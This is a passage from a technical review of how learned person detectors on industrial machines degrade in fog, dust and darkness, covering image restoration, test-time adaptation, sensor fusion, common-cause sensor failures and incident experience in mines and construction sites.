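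The assumption fails on pale surfaces. Suppose a whitewashed wall has values between 120 and 140 in clear air, and half its light gets through the fog (t = 0.5). The camera records values between 160 and 170. The software attributes 160 of that brightness to fog, sets t to 0.2, and turns the wall into a dark surface with values from 0 to 50. It would darken a worker's white overalls in the same way.

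Newer methods train a network on pairs of clear and foggy pictures, so that it learns to output the clear version. *PhysDNet* (2026) introduces a network that takes near-infrared pictures and lidar distances as input. During training only, a second output estimates A and t and applies the formula above. A small error in t changes the result in proportion to 1/t², so training concentrates on the thickest fog.

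PhysDNet's developers tested whether restoration helps detection by adding fog with β = 0.06 to 426 driving pictures, restoring them with several networks and running YOLOv8-M on the results. The table also gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of picture quality, from a separate test in lighter fog. PSNR equals 20·log₁₀(255/e), where e is the typical pixel error, so 20 decibels means an error of 10 percent of the brightness range and 40 decibels an error of 1 percent. The mAP also includes cyclists.

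| Input to the detector | PSNR (dB) | Vehicles (AP) | People (AP) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | – | 34.0 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
| Foggy picture | – | 18.1 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Restored by AOD-Net | 20.7 | 15.1 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Restored by DehazeFormer-T | 32.2 | 16.4 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| Restored by FFA-Net | 33.8 | 24.4 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| Restored by DEA-Net | 33.7 | 25.8 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| Restored by PhysDNet-L | 36.5 | 27.6 | 6.7 | 11.8 |

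The best network recovered 55 percent of the mAP lost to fog, and half of the loss for people. The detector did worse on pictures processed by AOD-Net or DehazeFormer-T than on the untouched foggy pictures. All the scores are low because nobody had retrained the detector for near-infrared pictures, so comparing rows is more informative than the individual scores.

Two features of the test favour PhysDNet. The developers added fog to the pictures but not to the lidar data, so the network had distance measurements that a real lidar would partly lose in fog. When they removed the lidar input, the PSNR of PhysDNet-L fell from 36.5 to 30.6 decibels. The test fog also followed the same formula used in training, but it was denser than any fog in the training data, where β was at most 0.04.

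Restoration also takes time. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, PhysDNet-L takes 26 milliseconds to restore a tile of 256 by 256 pixels. A picture of 1,280 by 960 pixels is split into 35 overlapping tiles, which take 0.9 seconds if the computer processes them one after another. That is as long a delay as combining nine frames. Restorers based on diffusion, the method behind many image generators, take 3 to 17 seconds for a single image the size of one tile.

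### How a better-looking picture can be worse for a detector

PSNR averages error over the whole picture, so losing a distant worker, who occupies very little of it, barely changes the score. Suppose the typical pixel error after restoration is 5 grey levels, which gives a PSNR of 34.15 decibels. If the software also smooths away a worker who covers 300 of 1.2 million pixels and differs from the wall by 40 levels, the PSNR falls to 34.08, a change too small to notice. DehazeFormer-T and DEA-Net differ by only 1.5 decibels, yet one lowered the detector's mAP and the other raised it. Panwar and colleagues likewise found that PSNR and SSIM, a measure that compares local patterns of brightness, poorly predict how much a restorer helps detection.

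Restored pictures also contain artifacts, such as bright rims around objects where the estimate of t is too coarse to follow the outline, and these are another distribution shift for the detector. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Techniques for Learning to Dehaze and Beyond*, observed the effect on 4,332 photographs, mostly of traffic in real haze. AOD-Net raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 0.541 to 0.563 but lowered that of RetinaNet, another detector, from 0.531 to 0.419. The researchers suspect that more elaborate detectors fit clean images too closely, and note that AOD-Net produces smooth pictures with little contrast.

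Training the detector on restored pictures removes much of this mismatch. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of methods for aerial and satellite pictures, reports that detection then depends much less on the choice of restorer. But training on restored pictures does not reliably improve detection. Narayanan and colleagues restored the training and test pictures from their field of real smoke. On aerial pictures, the best of seven restorers raised Faster R-CNN's score from 38.1 to 50.1, but five of the seven lowered YOLOX's score. On pictures from a ground robot, most of the restorers improved YOLOX's score, in the best case from 20.9 to 32.2. A developer therefore has to test the particular pair of restorer and detector on pictures taken from the camera's intended position.

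Another approach trains the two networks together. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) treats them as a chain in which small disturbances, such as the noise that dehazing amplifies along with the contrast, can grow from one step to the next. Its method beat other combinations by 2 to 3 points of mAP on images with real haze and on dark photographs.

### Choosing between training and restoration

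In direct comparisons, training a detector on foggy pictures usually works better than restoring the pictures before detection. Panwar and colleagues found this, and Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, which tested small drones against the sky in five densities of artificial fog. Fog harmed detection mainly by causing misses. Including fog in the training gave the most consistent improvement, and restoration helped most when the detector had been trained only on clear pictures. Restoration is therefore mainly an option for a plant that has bought a detector and cannot retrain it.

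Plants usually have plenty of dusty video but few labels for it. Liu and colleagues tested a way to train a detector on hazy pictures that needs labelled boxes only for the clean ones. They attached a small classifier to the backbone of Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines objects, and trained it to tell clean pictures from hazy ones. They also trained the backbone to make the classifier fail, which pushes the backbone towards features that look the same in both. On the real haze photographs, this raised the mAP from 0.457 to 0.612 without restoration. Using a restorer with a version of the detector adapted to restored pictures gave 0.634, so restoration can add to the gain from adaptation.

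### Models that adapt during use

After training, a machine may encounter a kind of dust on site that nobody foresaw. Test-time adaptation lets the network adjust itself to the images it receives. The simplest form updates the normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature had an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and a person in the image produces a value of 18. This normalises to (18 − 10)/4 = 2. If dust halves all the feature's values, the person produces 9, which normalises to (9 − 10)/4 = −0.25 with the training statistics. The dusty images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and using these gives (9 − 5)/2 = 2 again.

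The new statistics depend on what is in front of the camera. If a group of workers fills the picture and raises the average to 8, the same person's value falls to 0.5. *AcTTA* (2026) describes this bias towards the current images as a structural weakness, particularly under severe degradation or rapid change.

Other methods update the network's weights, using its own confident outputs as labels. This can reinforce errors. In a dusty hall, a network that confidently labels a pale shape as part of the wall may learn to ignore pale shapes, including workers. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) describes how such wrong labels accumulate until the model collapses. It limits this with a second, slowly changing copy of the network that supplies steadier labels.

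*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks are unsuitable for judging stability over long periods, when models are highly prone to collapse. One of its tests runs through a sequence of severe corruptions 20 times. Developers also have to check that an adapted network still works on clear images. *Continual Adaptation* (2025) tests detectors on ordinary COCO images again after they have adapted to corrupted ones.

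A network that changes in service is hard to approve because test results apply only to the weights the developers tested. After a week of adaptation, two identical machines in different halls contain different networks, and nobody has measured the miss rate of either. The developers would have to show that no plausible sequence of images, including a month of empty floor, can make the network miss people more often than permitted. After an accident, investigators would also need the exact weights from that moment. Developers can more easily collect the dusty images, adapt a copy of the network offline, test it and install it as a new version. The machine could also switch between a few fixed networks that have all passed the tests, although the switching rule would also need testing.

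### Randomised smoothing

None of these remedies comes with a guarantee, because each rests on tests with a limited number of images. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical one. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs a classifier on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p₁ and every other answer at most p₂, no change to the image smaller than

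R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, R is 0.125 × (1.645 + 1.645), or 0.41. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million values. If all of them change equally, the guarantee covers a change of up to 0.00037 in each, about a tenth of one grey level. A thin dust cloud that brightens the whole picture by 10 percent of the range produces a change of 111, or 270 times R. Even a single radiation spot that turns one black pixel white produces a change about four times R.

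Adding more noise increases R, but the noise soon hides the worker. The method also takes a lot of computing, since with 1,000 noisy copies per image and ten images per second, the classifier has to run 10,000 times a second. The guarantee only keeps the answer constant, so if the classifier wrongly reports an empty floor, it will do the same for every image within the radius.

The method suits deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for a tiny change that alters the result, whereas dust makes a large change of a fairly predictable kind. Pettersen and Zhu give a similar reason for not using resistance to attacks as a measure of safe operation in bad weather, which is that the images attackers construct do not usually resemble bad weather. Their own scale, fog strength, fits the question better, but it yields a test result for 100 photographs rather than a proof.

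### When the information is gone

All these methods work with what the sensor recorded, so none can outperform the ideal observer, which also misses most workers once the fog is thick enough. Restoration deteriorates well before that point. In the *PhysDNet* tests, the medium-sized version's PSNR fell from 32 decibels at a fog density of β = 0.04 to 26 at 0.06 and 16 at 0.10, where the typical pixel error is about 15 percent of the brightness range. Its training data did not include the last two densities, so unfamiliar fog explains part of the decline.

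An image-restoration model produces a picture even when the input has lost all information about the scene. Suppose opaque fog hides a floor with a brightness of 100, and a worker in a jacket with a brightness of 200 stands at a certain spot in 1 of 1,000 training pictures. A network trained to minimize mean squared error will output 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 200 = 100.1 at that spot, which gives a clean picture of an empty floor. A diffusion model, which generates one plausible scene instead of an average, would also show an empty floor almost every time.

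Such a picture is more dangerous than the fog it replaced, because both a human supervisor and a degradation monitor may wrongly judge the view to be clear. The monitor should therefore check the raw image. The developers of PhysDNet recommend using it only with other sensors, an uncertainty estimate and hardware fail-safes. If the raw image contains no trace of the worker, the software can at best detect that the view is obscured and stop the machine.

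## What additional sensors add, and when they fail together

When a camera image contains no trace of a worker, only another measurement can help. A thermal camera may still record body heat through thin smoke, and a radar may still receive an echo. The value of a second sensor depends on whether it works in the conditions where the first fails.

### What each sensor still detects

| Sensor | Dust and fog | Darkness | Glare | What it can't distinguish |
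|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Nearby objects, at reduced contrast | Little without lamps | Nothing in saturated areas | A worker from a wall of the same brightness |
| Thermal camera | Warm objects, through thin haze | As by day | Mostly unaffected | A person from a machine housing at the same temperature |
| Lidar | Objects at short range, mixed with echoes from the dust | As by day | Mostly unaffected | A dense cloud from a solid object |
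| Radar | Almost everything it detects in clear air | As by day | Unaffected | Two people close together; a ghost from a real object |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Objects within a few metres | As by day | Unaffected | A person from any other object at the same distance |

In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues compared several of these sensors in a fog chamber and on 10,000 kilometres of winter roads in northern Europe. When fog cut visibility below 50 metres, the lidar's range fell to about 25 metres. The fog hardly affected the radar, but the radar's angular resolution was only 1 degree. At 50 metres, 1 degree covers 87 centimetres, so two workers standing side by side can merge into one echo.

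Radar also has particular trouble detecting people. *DSERT-RoLL* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents 22,000 driving frames, with each scene recorded by ordinary, thermal and event cameras, lidar and radar. (An event camera reports only changes in brightness at each pixel.) In low light, the same type of three-dimensional detector had an average precision of 33.6 for pedestrians with lidar and 3.7 with radar. In clear weather, the radar version scored 0.2. According to *DSERT-RoLL*, radar detects small objects poorly and is more sensitive to moving targets than to stationary ones, so a worker who stands still is hard to detect.

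Thermal cameras did much better. In low light, a two-dimensional detector scored 49.5 for pedestrians on thermal images and 19.9 on ordinary ones.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Fusion means combining data from several sensors. In early fusion, the software joins the raw data before a single network processes them, for example by adding lidar distances to an image as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. In middle fusion, each sensor has its own backbone and the network combines the feature maps, often on a grid of the floor seen from above. In late fusion, each sensor has a complete detector, and a rule combines the detectors' boxes or decisions.

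Late fusion discards evidence that is too weak to trigger either detector alone. Suppose a camera and a thermal camera each record a worker with a separability d′ of 3, and their noise is independent. With the earlier threshold of 4.26 standard deviations, each misses the worker about 90 percent of the time. If the machine stops when either one reports a person, it misses the worker 80 percent of the time and raises twice as many false alarms as with one detector. An ideal observer that adds the two measurements before applying a threshold has a d′ of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2, and misses the worker about half the time at the same false-alarm rate as one detector.

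When sensor data is combined earlier, a fault in one sensor can spread to the whole network. Early and middle fusion also require precise alignment, because the software has to know which pixel corresponds to which lidar point. *DSERT-RoLL* reports that random errors of 5 centimetres and 5 degrees in the sensors' assumed positions reduced AP for vehicles from 90.3 to 89.0 in clear weather and from 71.4 to 68.5 in fog. Late fusion is less accurate in theory, but engineers can test each detector separately and see which one failed.

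### When sensors disagree

If the camera reports a person and the lidar does not, the machine needs a rule for whether to stop. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1 percent of people, raises a false alarm in 1 percent of empty scenes, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, stop if either reports a person | 0.01% | 2% |
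| Two sensors, stop only if both do | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, stop if at least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Stopping when either sensor reports a person suits a safety function, but it doubles the false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree suits a system whose false alarms are themselves dangerous, such as one that brakes hard in traffic, but the machine then misses more people than it would with either sensor alone.

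Two-out-of-three voting can be the worst choice in dust, because a cloud that blinds the camera and the lidar leaves the radar as the only working sensor, and the other two outvote it.

### The common-cause calculation

All of these figures depend on independence. Two sensors that each miss 1 percent of people would jointly miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a share c of each sensor's misses has a cause that disables both at once, such as a dust cloud. If each sensor misses a person with probability p, the probability that both do is

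P(both miss) = c·p + ((1 − c)·p)²

With p = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.001 + 0.00008, or about 1 in 1,000. If the two sensors failed independently, it would be 1 in 10,000. Sharing 1 percent of the misses doubles that independent rate, and sharing a tenth makes it about ten times as high. A third sensor barely helps if the same cloud blinds it too, because the first term stays at 0.001.

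A share of 10 percent may be optimistic. Suppose dust fills the hall 1 percent of the time, and each sensor misses 90 percent of people in dust and 0.1 percent in clear air. Each sensor's average miss rate is still about 1 percent, but both sensors miss the same person about 0.8 percent of the time, or 1 in 120, because almost all the misses occur in dust. If a test reported only each sensor's average, a reader who assumed the sensors fail independently would underestimate the pair's miss rate by a factor of about 80.

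The benefit of additional sensors depends on how differently they fail. In an example from Visage Technologies, a camera and a lidar mounted side by side both fail in a dust cloud, while a radar in the same place keeps working. The company also recommends mounting sensors away from where dust arises and cleaning them automatically. Shared power supplies, computers and training data can also make sensors fail together, and using a different type of sensor doesn't remove any of these causes.

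### Fusion in real bad weather

Bijelic and colleagues trained their networks only on clear-weather data and tested them on real fog, snow and rain. The table gives average precision (AP) for cars of moderate detection difficulty. A gated camera sends a laser flash and opens its shutter only after a delay, which excludes most of the light scattered back by nearby fog.

| Sensors and fusion | Clear | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
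|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera | 62.0 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All four, joined at the input | 76.6 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| All four, joined just before the boxes | 78.0 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All four, weighted by entropy | 85.6 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

In dense fog, two of the networks with four sensors scored about 10 points lower than the camera alone. They had learned in clear weather that an object in the image also appears in the lidar data, but this was no longer true in fog. The camera's higher score in fog is probably due to simpler scenes, with fewer cars hiding one another.

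The best network weights each sensor by its entropy, a measure of how varied the readings are within a small patch. A patch of uniform grey has zero entropy, and one split evenly between two brightness values has one bit. The network converts entropy into factors between 0 and 1 and multiplies the sensor's features by them, so it can give less weight to a region that fog has made uniform. Sensors were also switched off at random during training. The method's weakness is that random noise raises entropy too, so speckle from radiation could make a spoiled image look informative. For the easiest cars in dense fog, the weighted network did no better than the camera alone (87.7 against 87.9).

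Newer results show how much the benefit of additional sensors depends on the weather. Cho and colleagues added sensors to a lidar detector one after another and measured average precision (AP) for vehicles.

| Sensors | Clear | Fog | Heavy rain | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 82.9 | 65.7 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| Lidar and camera | 84.7 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 59.4 |
| Lidar and radar | 88.3 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
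| Lidar, radar and camera | 88.4 | 67.4 | 79.0 | 70.3 |
| The same with thermal and event cameras | 90.3 | 71.4 | 80.3 | 72.9 |

Radar added 16 points in heavy snow but fewer than 2 in fog. The camera added about 10 points in heavy rain and almost none in fog. These differences were not predictable from the results in clear weather.

The same dataset contains a common-cause failure, in which three cameras based on different physics all failed in heavy snow, perhaps because snow covered their lenses. A detector using thermal images scored 77.0 for vehicles in light snow but only 0.6 in heavy snow. The heavy-snow score was 13.4 with the ordinary camera, 0.1 with the event camera, and 16.6 with all three together. The heavy-snow test set has only 240 frames, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the drop is too large to be an accident of sampling.

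The evidence for detecting people is thinner and less favourable. The five-sensor network scored better than a lidar-only detector for pedestrians in normal light (50.3 against 40.2), but worse in low light (25.4 against 33.6) and light snow (55.1 against 72.5). The two networks differ in design, so the extra sensors may not have caused the lower scores, but they did not guarantee an improvement. The test data contain no pedestrians in fog, heavy rain or heavy snow, the conditions that matter most for a dusty workplace.

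### When the network relies on a degraded sensor

Adding a sensor can therefore do harm. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two existing lidar–radar detectors and sorted real driving data by how much of the image snow, rain or fog had obscured. With one detector, AP for cars on a map seen from above changed as follows:

| Network | Clean image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
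|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar only | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| Camera added, everything retrained | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| Camera added, with reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

The fully obscured image contained no information about cars, but the network still used features from it and lost a third of its score. The other detector's score fell only from 59.0 to 55.6.

The reliability map in the last row assigns each part of the image a value R between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the camera's features there by 0.2 + 0.8R. To train the map, people first label whole images as clean, mixed or fully obscured. The network learns from the clean and obscured images how well camera features should match lidar and radar features at the same spot, and these matches serve as training targets for the map. When Park and colleagues had the network learn the weights from detection errors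 alone, without the labels, both detectors did worse than with no weighting.

When the camera is useless, the map can only keep it from making detection worse. The map covers only the camera, so a lidar full of dust echoes would still cause detection errors. The extra branch also slowed the more accurate of the two detectors from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second, which adds about 0.05 seconds per frame, enough time for a person to walk about 8 centimetres.

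*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) points out a weakness in many fusion methods, which estimate reliability only for a whole sensor or a whole scene. If mud covers the left half of a camera lens, a single value for the camera can't distinguish the blocked part of the image from the clear part.

Networks that combine cameras and lidar usually depend more on the lidar. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) switched off the lidar of several such detectors, and mean average precision (mAP) fell to 0.0 although the cameras still worked. Losing the cameras did less damage. They added a second path that places image features on the bird's-eye-view map without using lidar. They trained this path on images alone, then trained the whole network with the lidar missing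 in a quarter of the samples and the cameras missing in another quarter. This raised mAP without lidar to as much as 34.7 and slightly improved results with both sensors working.

Other designs also lose more accuracy without lidar than without cameras. Training with randomly missing sensors let *MambaFusion* (2026) keep 85 percent of its mAP without cameras and 67 percent without lidar. In *SB-BEVFusion*'s (2026) comparison, the paper's own network was the most accurate with both sensors (0.67) and with lidar alone (0.64), but UniBEV was the most accurate with cameras alone (0.35). A builder who expects dust to disable the lidar might sensibly choose UniBEV, despite its lower accuracy with both sensors.

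A sensor failure caused by dust is harder to notice than a dead sensor, because the sensor stays connected and keeps delivering data in the right format. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in *Repair Before You Fuse*. One camera–lidar detector scored 85.9 for cars on clean data, but 45.1 in simulated fog, 42.0 in rain and 34.6 in snow. The team inserted small trainable modules just before the point where the network combines the sensors and left everything else unchanged. The scores rose to 60.3 in fog, 62.2 in rain and 54.7 in snow, with no loss on clean data. That is a large gain for a small change, but in snow the repaired detector still loses more than a third of its clean score.

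### The case for cameras alone

Given these problems, some developers prefer to use only cameras. In their review of methods for protecting pedestrians, Zhang and colleagues note that cameras are cheap, easy to install and already common, and that they capture visual detail that lidar and radar lack, such as a person's pose. A camera-only system also doesn't have to align different kinds of sensor or resolve conflicts between them. The results of Bijelic and colleagues partly support this position, since their camera alone beat two of the fused networks in dense fog.

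Lidar is also an imperfect fallback. IZMD's *ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026), a summary from a research centre at the University of Wuppertal, reports that recent lidar detectors are about as vulnerable to deliberate attacks as older ones, and that they stop detecting pedestrians and cyclists before other objects. Deliberate attacks differ from natural interference such as dust, but the result is still a reason not to treat lidar detections as ground truth.

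One argument against relying on ordinary cameras alone is that darkness and glare affect every camera in the hall at once. Extra cameras can see around pallets, but they don't help when a power cut turns off the lights. Ordinary cameras are also worse at locating objects in three dimensions. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the better of two detectors using a pair of ordinary cameras scored 35.5 for vehicles in three dimensions in clear weather, compared with 86.1 for the best lidar detector. A machine that must stop when someone comes within 2 metres needs to measure that distance accurately. The crashes in the Tesla investigation also occurred in conditions that impair cameras, but it is impossible to tell from them how often radar would have prevented a crash.

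Cameras alone may be good enough for a warning system in a well-lit hall. If a machine has to stop for people in dust or darkness, the evidence supports adding a sensor that fails under different conditions, provided that the fusion method can ignore whichever sensor is degraded.

### Pairing a learned detector with a simpler device

The second device can be a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a flat field, usually near the floor, and stops the machine when anything solid enters. It does not have to recognise people and needs no training data, so unfamiliar clothing and poses matter much less. It also tends to fail in the opposite direction from a network. The scanner detects dust as an obstacle and stops the machine, whereas dust in front of a camera makes the network report an empty floor.

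The scanner also reacts to pallets and vehicles, which causes false stops. Suppose transport vehicles cross the field 12 times an hour and each stop lasts 20 seconds. The machine would then stand still for 4 minutes an hour, or about 7 percent of the time. Plumes of dust would cause more stops. Kurzidem and colleagues hope to use learned detection to avoid this kind of loss, as well as the low speeds at which many robots now have to run near people.

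Letting the network overrule the scanner whenever it identifies a vehicle and no person makes the network responsible for safety again. At 12 vehicles an hour, if a worker walks beside one vehicle in 100 and the network misses one such worker in four, the machine will keep running with a worker in the field 12 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.03 times an hour, or about once every 33 hours. Kurzidem and colleagues' target was fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

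A safer division is to have the scanner stop the machine whenever someone enters an inner zone, and the network only slow it when it detects someone in an outer zone. If the network misses a person, the scanner then stops the machine abruptly before a collision. But the inner zone must be large enough for the machine to stop from full speed, since the network may not have slowed it. The arrangement can save production time by avoiding hard stops, but it cannot justify a smaller protected area. The network can also detect people the scanner misses, such as someone leaning over the beam.

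Kurzidem and colleagues use plain motion detection as their fallback, with depth images to make it more stable. It costs less because it can run on the same cameras, but sharing them creates a common cause of failure, since a dirty lens can disable both methods. Adding radar would remove that weakness, but a worker who lies motionless could still be missed because radar also responds best to movement. A manual reset after every detected entry would protect that worker, but every false alarm would then require someone to walk to the reset button, in addition to causing a stop.

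## Experience in mines, construction sites, factories and nuclear plants

Heavy industry already uses driverless trucks, warning cameras and robots, but public evidence of how well they detect people is uneven. Incident reports describe how a system failed but leave out the encounters that went well, so they rarely yield a failure rate. Field trials give rates, but most are small, and the system's developers often ran them.

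### Mines

Mines worldwide operated 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024). A control system assigns each truck a path, and the truck brakes by itself when its sensors, which include lidar, detect an obstacle. Manned vehicles nearby broadcast their positions. Detection can therefore stop a truck, but the public reports do not identify the software, which may use simpler methods than trained networks.

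Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries from the Western Australian regulator of incidents involving these trucks between 2010 and 2021. Ten describe a truck losing traction on a wet road. Eighteen describe a manned vehicle entering a truck's assigned path, and seven of those ended in a collision. Dust is not given as a cause in any of the truck incidents that the review quotes.

Some collisions happened even though the truck had detected the obstacle. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision in 2014, when a driverless truck turned into the path of a manned water cart. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 kilometres per hour, could not stop in time. The cart's driver, who received minor injuries, was not fully aware of the truck's intended path. The turning loop was in the control system, but nobody had marked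 it on the ground.

Rain makes such collisions more likely even if the sensors work perfectly. At 40 kilometres per hour, a truck that takes one second to respond and then slows by 2 metres per second every second needs about 42 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the braking, it needs about 73 metres, so a detector that finds a vehicle at 60 metres leaves enough room to stop only on the dry road. In 2019, two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine, at only 27 and 14 kilometres per hour. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports that a company spokesperson blamed slick roads. The state's code of practice for autonomous mining offered only a general statement about suspending work in adverse weather.

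Other incidents followed a loss of communications. In February 2019, a reversing truck stopped when it lost its wireless connection. When the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it. The truck stayed still at first, but then reversed into the parked truck. After a driverless truck and an excavator collided at the Goonyella mine in Queensland, inspectors advised mines to review how they restart after communications outages. The chief inspector told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects.

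In October 2018, an autonomous drill rig hit a parked light vehicle while moving to a new location. This is the most likely case of a missed obstacle, but the published summary does not explain why the rig failed to avoid the vehicle. After the collision, the mine stopped its other autonomous machines and tested their hazard detection.

Automated trucks can also fail to detect people on foot. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two workers who went to recover two trucks that had stopped after a communications trailer failed. Staff had deactivated the light vehicles in the area, which removed the electronic safety zone around them. That zone depended on transmitters in the vehicles, and the workers on foot had none. The trucks resumed automatic operation and drove forward as the workers were boarding or about to board. The regulator lists the trucks'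 failure to detect a person about to board as one of the contributory causes.

The dump-truck trial by Otsuki and colleagues, which used a single mannequin, remains the closest thing to a field test of person detection in dust. A larger test in darkness comes from aerial search and rescue. *AegisBench* (2026) ran a YOLOv11 detector, trained on search-and-rescue images, on 300 real drone pictures taken at dusk or night. The detector found 2 of the 759 people in them. The pictures came from a different collection than the training data, so darkness may not explain every miss. But artificial darkening alone reduced recall from 0.87–0.89 on clean images to 0.18–0.23 at the mildest level, across three runs.

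Object recognition may be used underground to find miners after an accident. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario* (2025) addresses the shortage of suitable training images with 7,049 pictures that a four-legged robot took of miners in postures likely in an emergency. The largest errors its developers discuss are misclassifications, which they attribute to too few examples of some postures. They trained and validated five detectors on pictures from this one dataset, so the results do not show how well a detector would work in an unfamiliar mine.

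Many trucks with human drivers carry collision-warning systems, but buyers have no public failure rates to compare. In a talk on haul-truck safety, Bickson (2022) noted a lack of test methods for false alarms, extensive assessment of what the systems can and cannot do, and standard tests or simulations.

### Construction sites and off-road vehicles

On construction sites, these systems usually look for people in a vehicle's blind spot, and they usually warn someone instead of braking. The ToolBox Spotter is an early example with published results. Its cameras feed a detector trained on 15,870 labelled construction scenes (Eiffert, Wendel and colleagues, 2021, *Toolbox Spotter*). When the detector finds a person, a wristband vibrates for two seconds. The system also checks image quality and alerts the operator when it is outside its operating conditions, which makes it a simple degradation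 monitor.

Eiffert and colleagues, who work for the manufacturer, tested three settings on 34 clips of about 20 seconds each, recorded on vehicles, on indoor machinery and beside roads. The clips include glare, blur, dust and clutter, but the team did not report separate results for each condition. They set aside another group of clips in which a human labeller had trouble finding the person.

| Setting | Precision | Recall per frame | People who triggered an alert | The same in difficult clips |
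|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.84 | 0.82 | 100% | 53% |
| Reactive (shortest delay) | 0.75 | 0.91 | 100% | 53% |
| Certain (fewest false alarms) | 0.90 | 0.73 | 97% | 47% |

The perfect score in two settings comes from about 11 minutes of video. If each clip showed one person, a system that found all 34 could still have a true miss rate of up to 8 percent. With the first two settings, just over half the alerts came within 0.6 seconds of the person entering the picture. Eiffert and colleagues compare this with human reaction times of 0.2 to 0.25 seconds without distractions and over 0.5 seconds with them. But the driver's reaction time adds to the system's delay. A vehicle reversing at 10 kilometres per hour covers 2.4 metres during 0.6 seconds of detection and 0.25 seconds of reaction, before the driver begins to brake.

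Site surveillance is an easier task because nobody has to react within a second. *DEEVA* (Awalgaonkar, Zheng and Gurciullo, 2020) describes ExxonMobil's package, which reached a mean average precision of about 92 percent on five types of construction vehicle. The paper gives no separate figures for dust or darkness.

The most detailed off-road results for detecting people come from orchards. Researchers at the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) of Carnegie Mellon University put cameras on a tractor and a pickup truck and labelled 76,000 images of people. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, trained several detectors on these images. The table compares MS-CNN, then a leading detector for city streets, with one the team designed for the orchards. The score is the percentage of people found, averaged over false-alarm rates from one in ten images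 to one in a thousand.

| People in the picture | MS-CNN | Orchard detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible | 60.7 | 67.3 |
| Partly hidden | 40.9 | 47.2 |
| Heavily hidden | 7.3 | 16.8 |
| Small in the picture | 30.3 | 47.6 |
| Typical pose | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Falling, lying down or on a ladder | 19.1 | 41.1 |

These detectors are old, and newer ones would score higher. The results still matter because both detectors did much worse on people who had fallen, and someone who has fallen in front of a tractor cannot get out of the way. At the camera's 7.5 images per second, the permitted false alarm rates also ranged from one every two minutes to one every 1.3 seconds, far too many for a machine that stops each time.

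A detector trained on pictures from one kind of site can do much worse at another. The orchard detector scored 61.1 on apple orchards after training only on apple orchards, and 43.4 after training only on orange groves. Training on both raised the score to 65.8, but adding city pictures to that mixture lowered it to 62.9. A mining or construction company that buys a detector trained elsewhere should therefore expect to add its own images, as the makers of the ToolBox Spotter do at each new kind of site.

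In *Putting image manipulations in context*, the same group (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) tested person detectors on images with slight blur and haze, using stereo images to make the haze depend on distance. In some cases, performance dropped catastrophically after changes that a person would barely notice. In the worst examples for the MS-CNN detector, moderate blur or haze lowered its score for a person so much that a threshold low enough to keep the detection would produce 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms. If the original threshold gave one false alarm in 10,000 images, or one every 22 minutes, a thousandfold increase would mean one every 1.3 seconds. The group picked these images because they changed the most, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

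Newer pedestrian-warning cameras have had more independent testing on road cars, where reflective workwear turned out to be a problem.

### Factories and foundries

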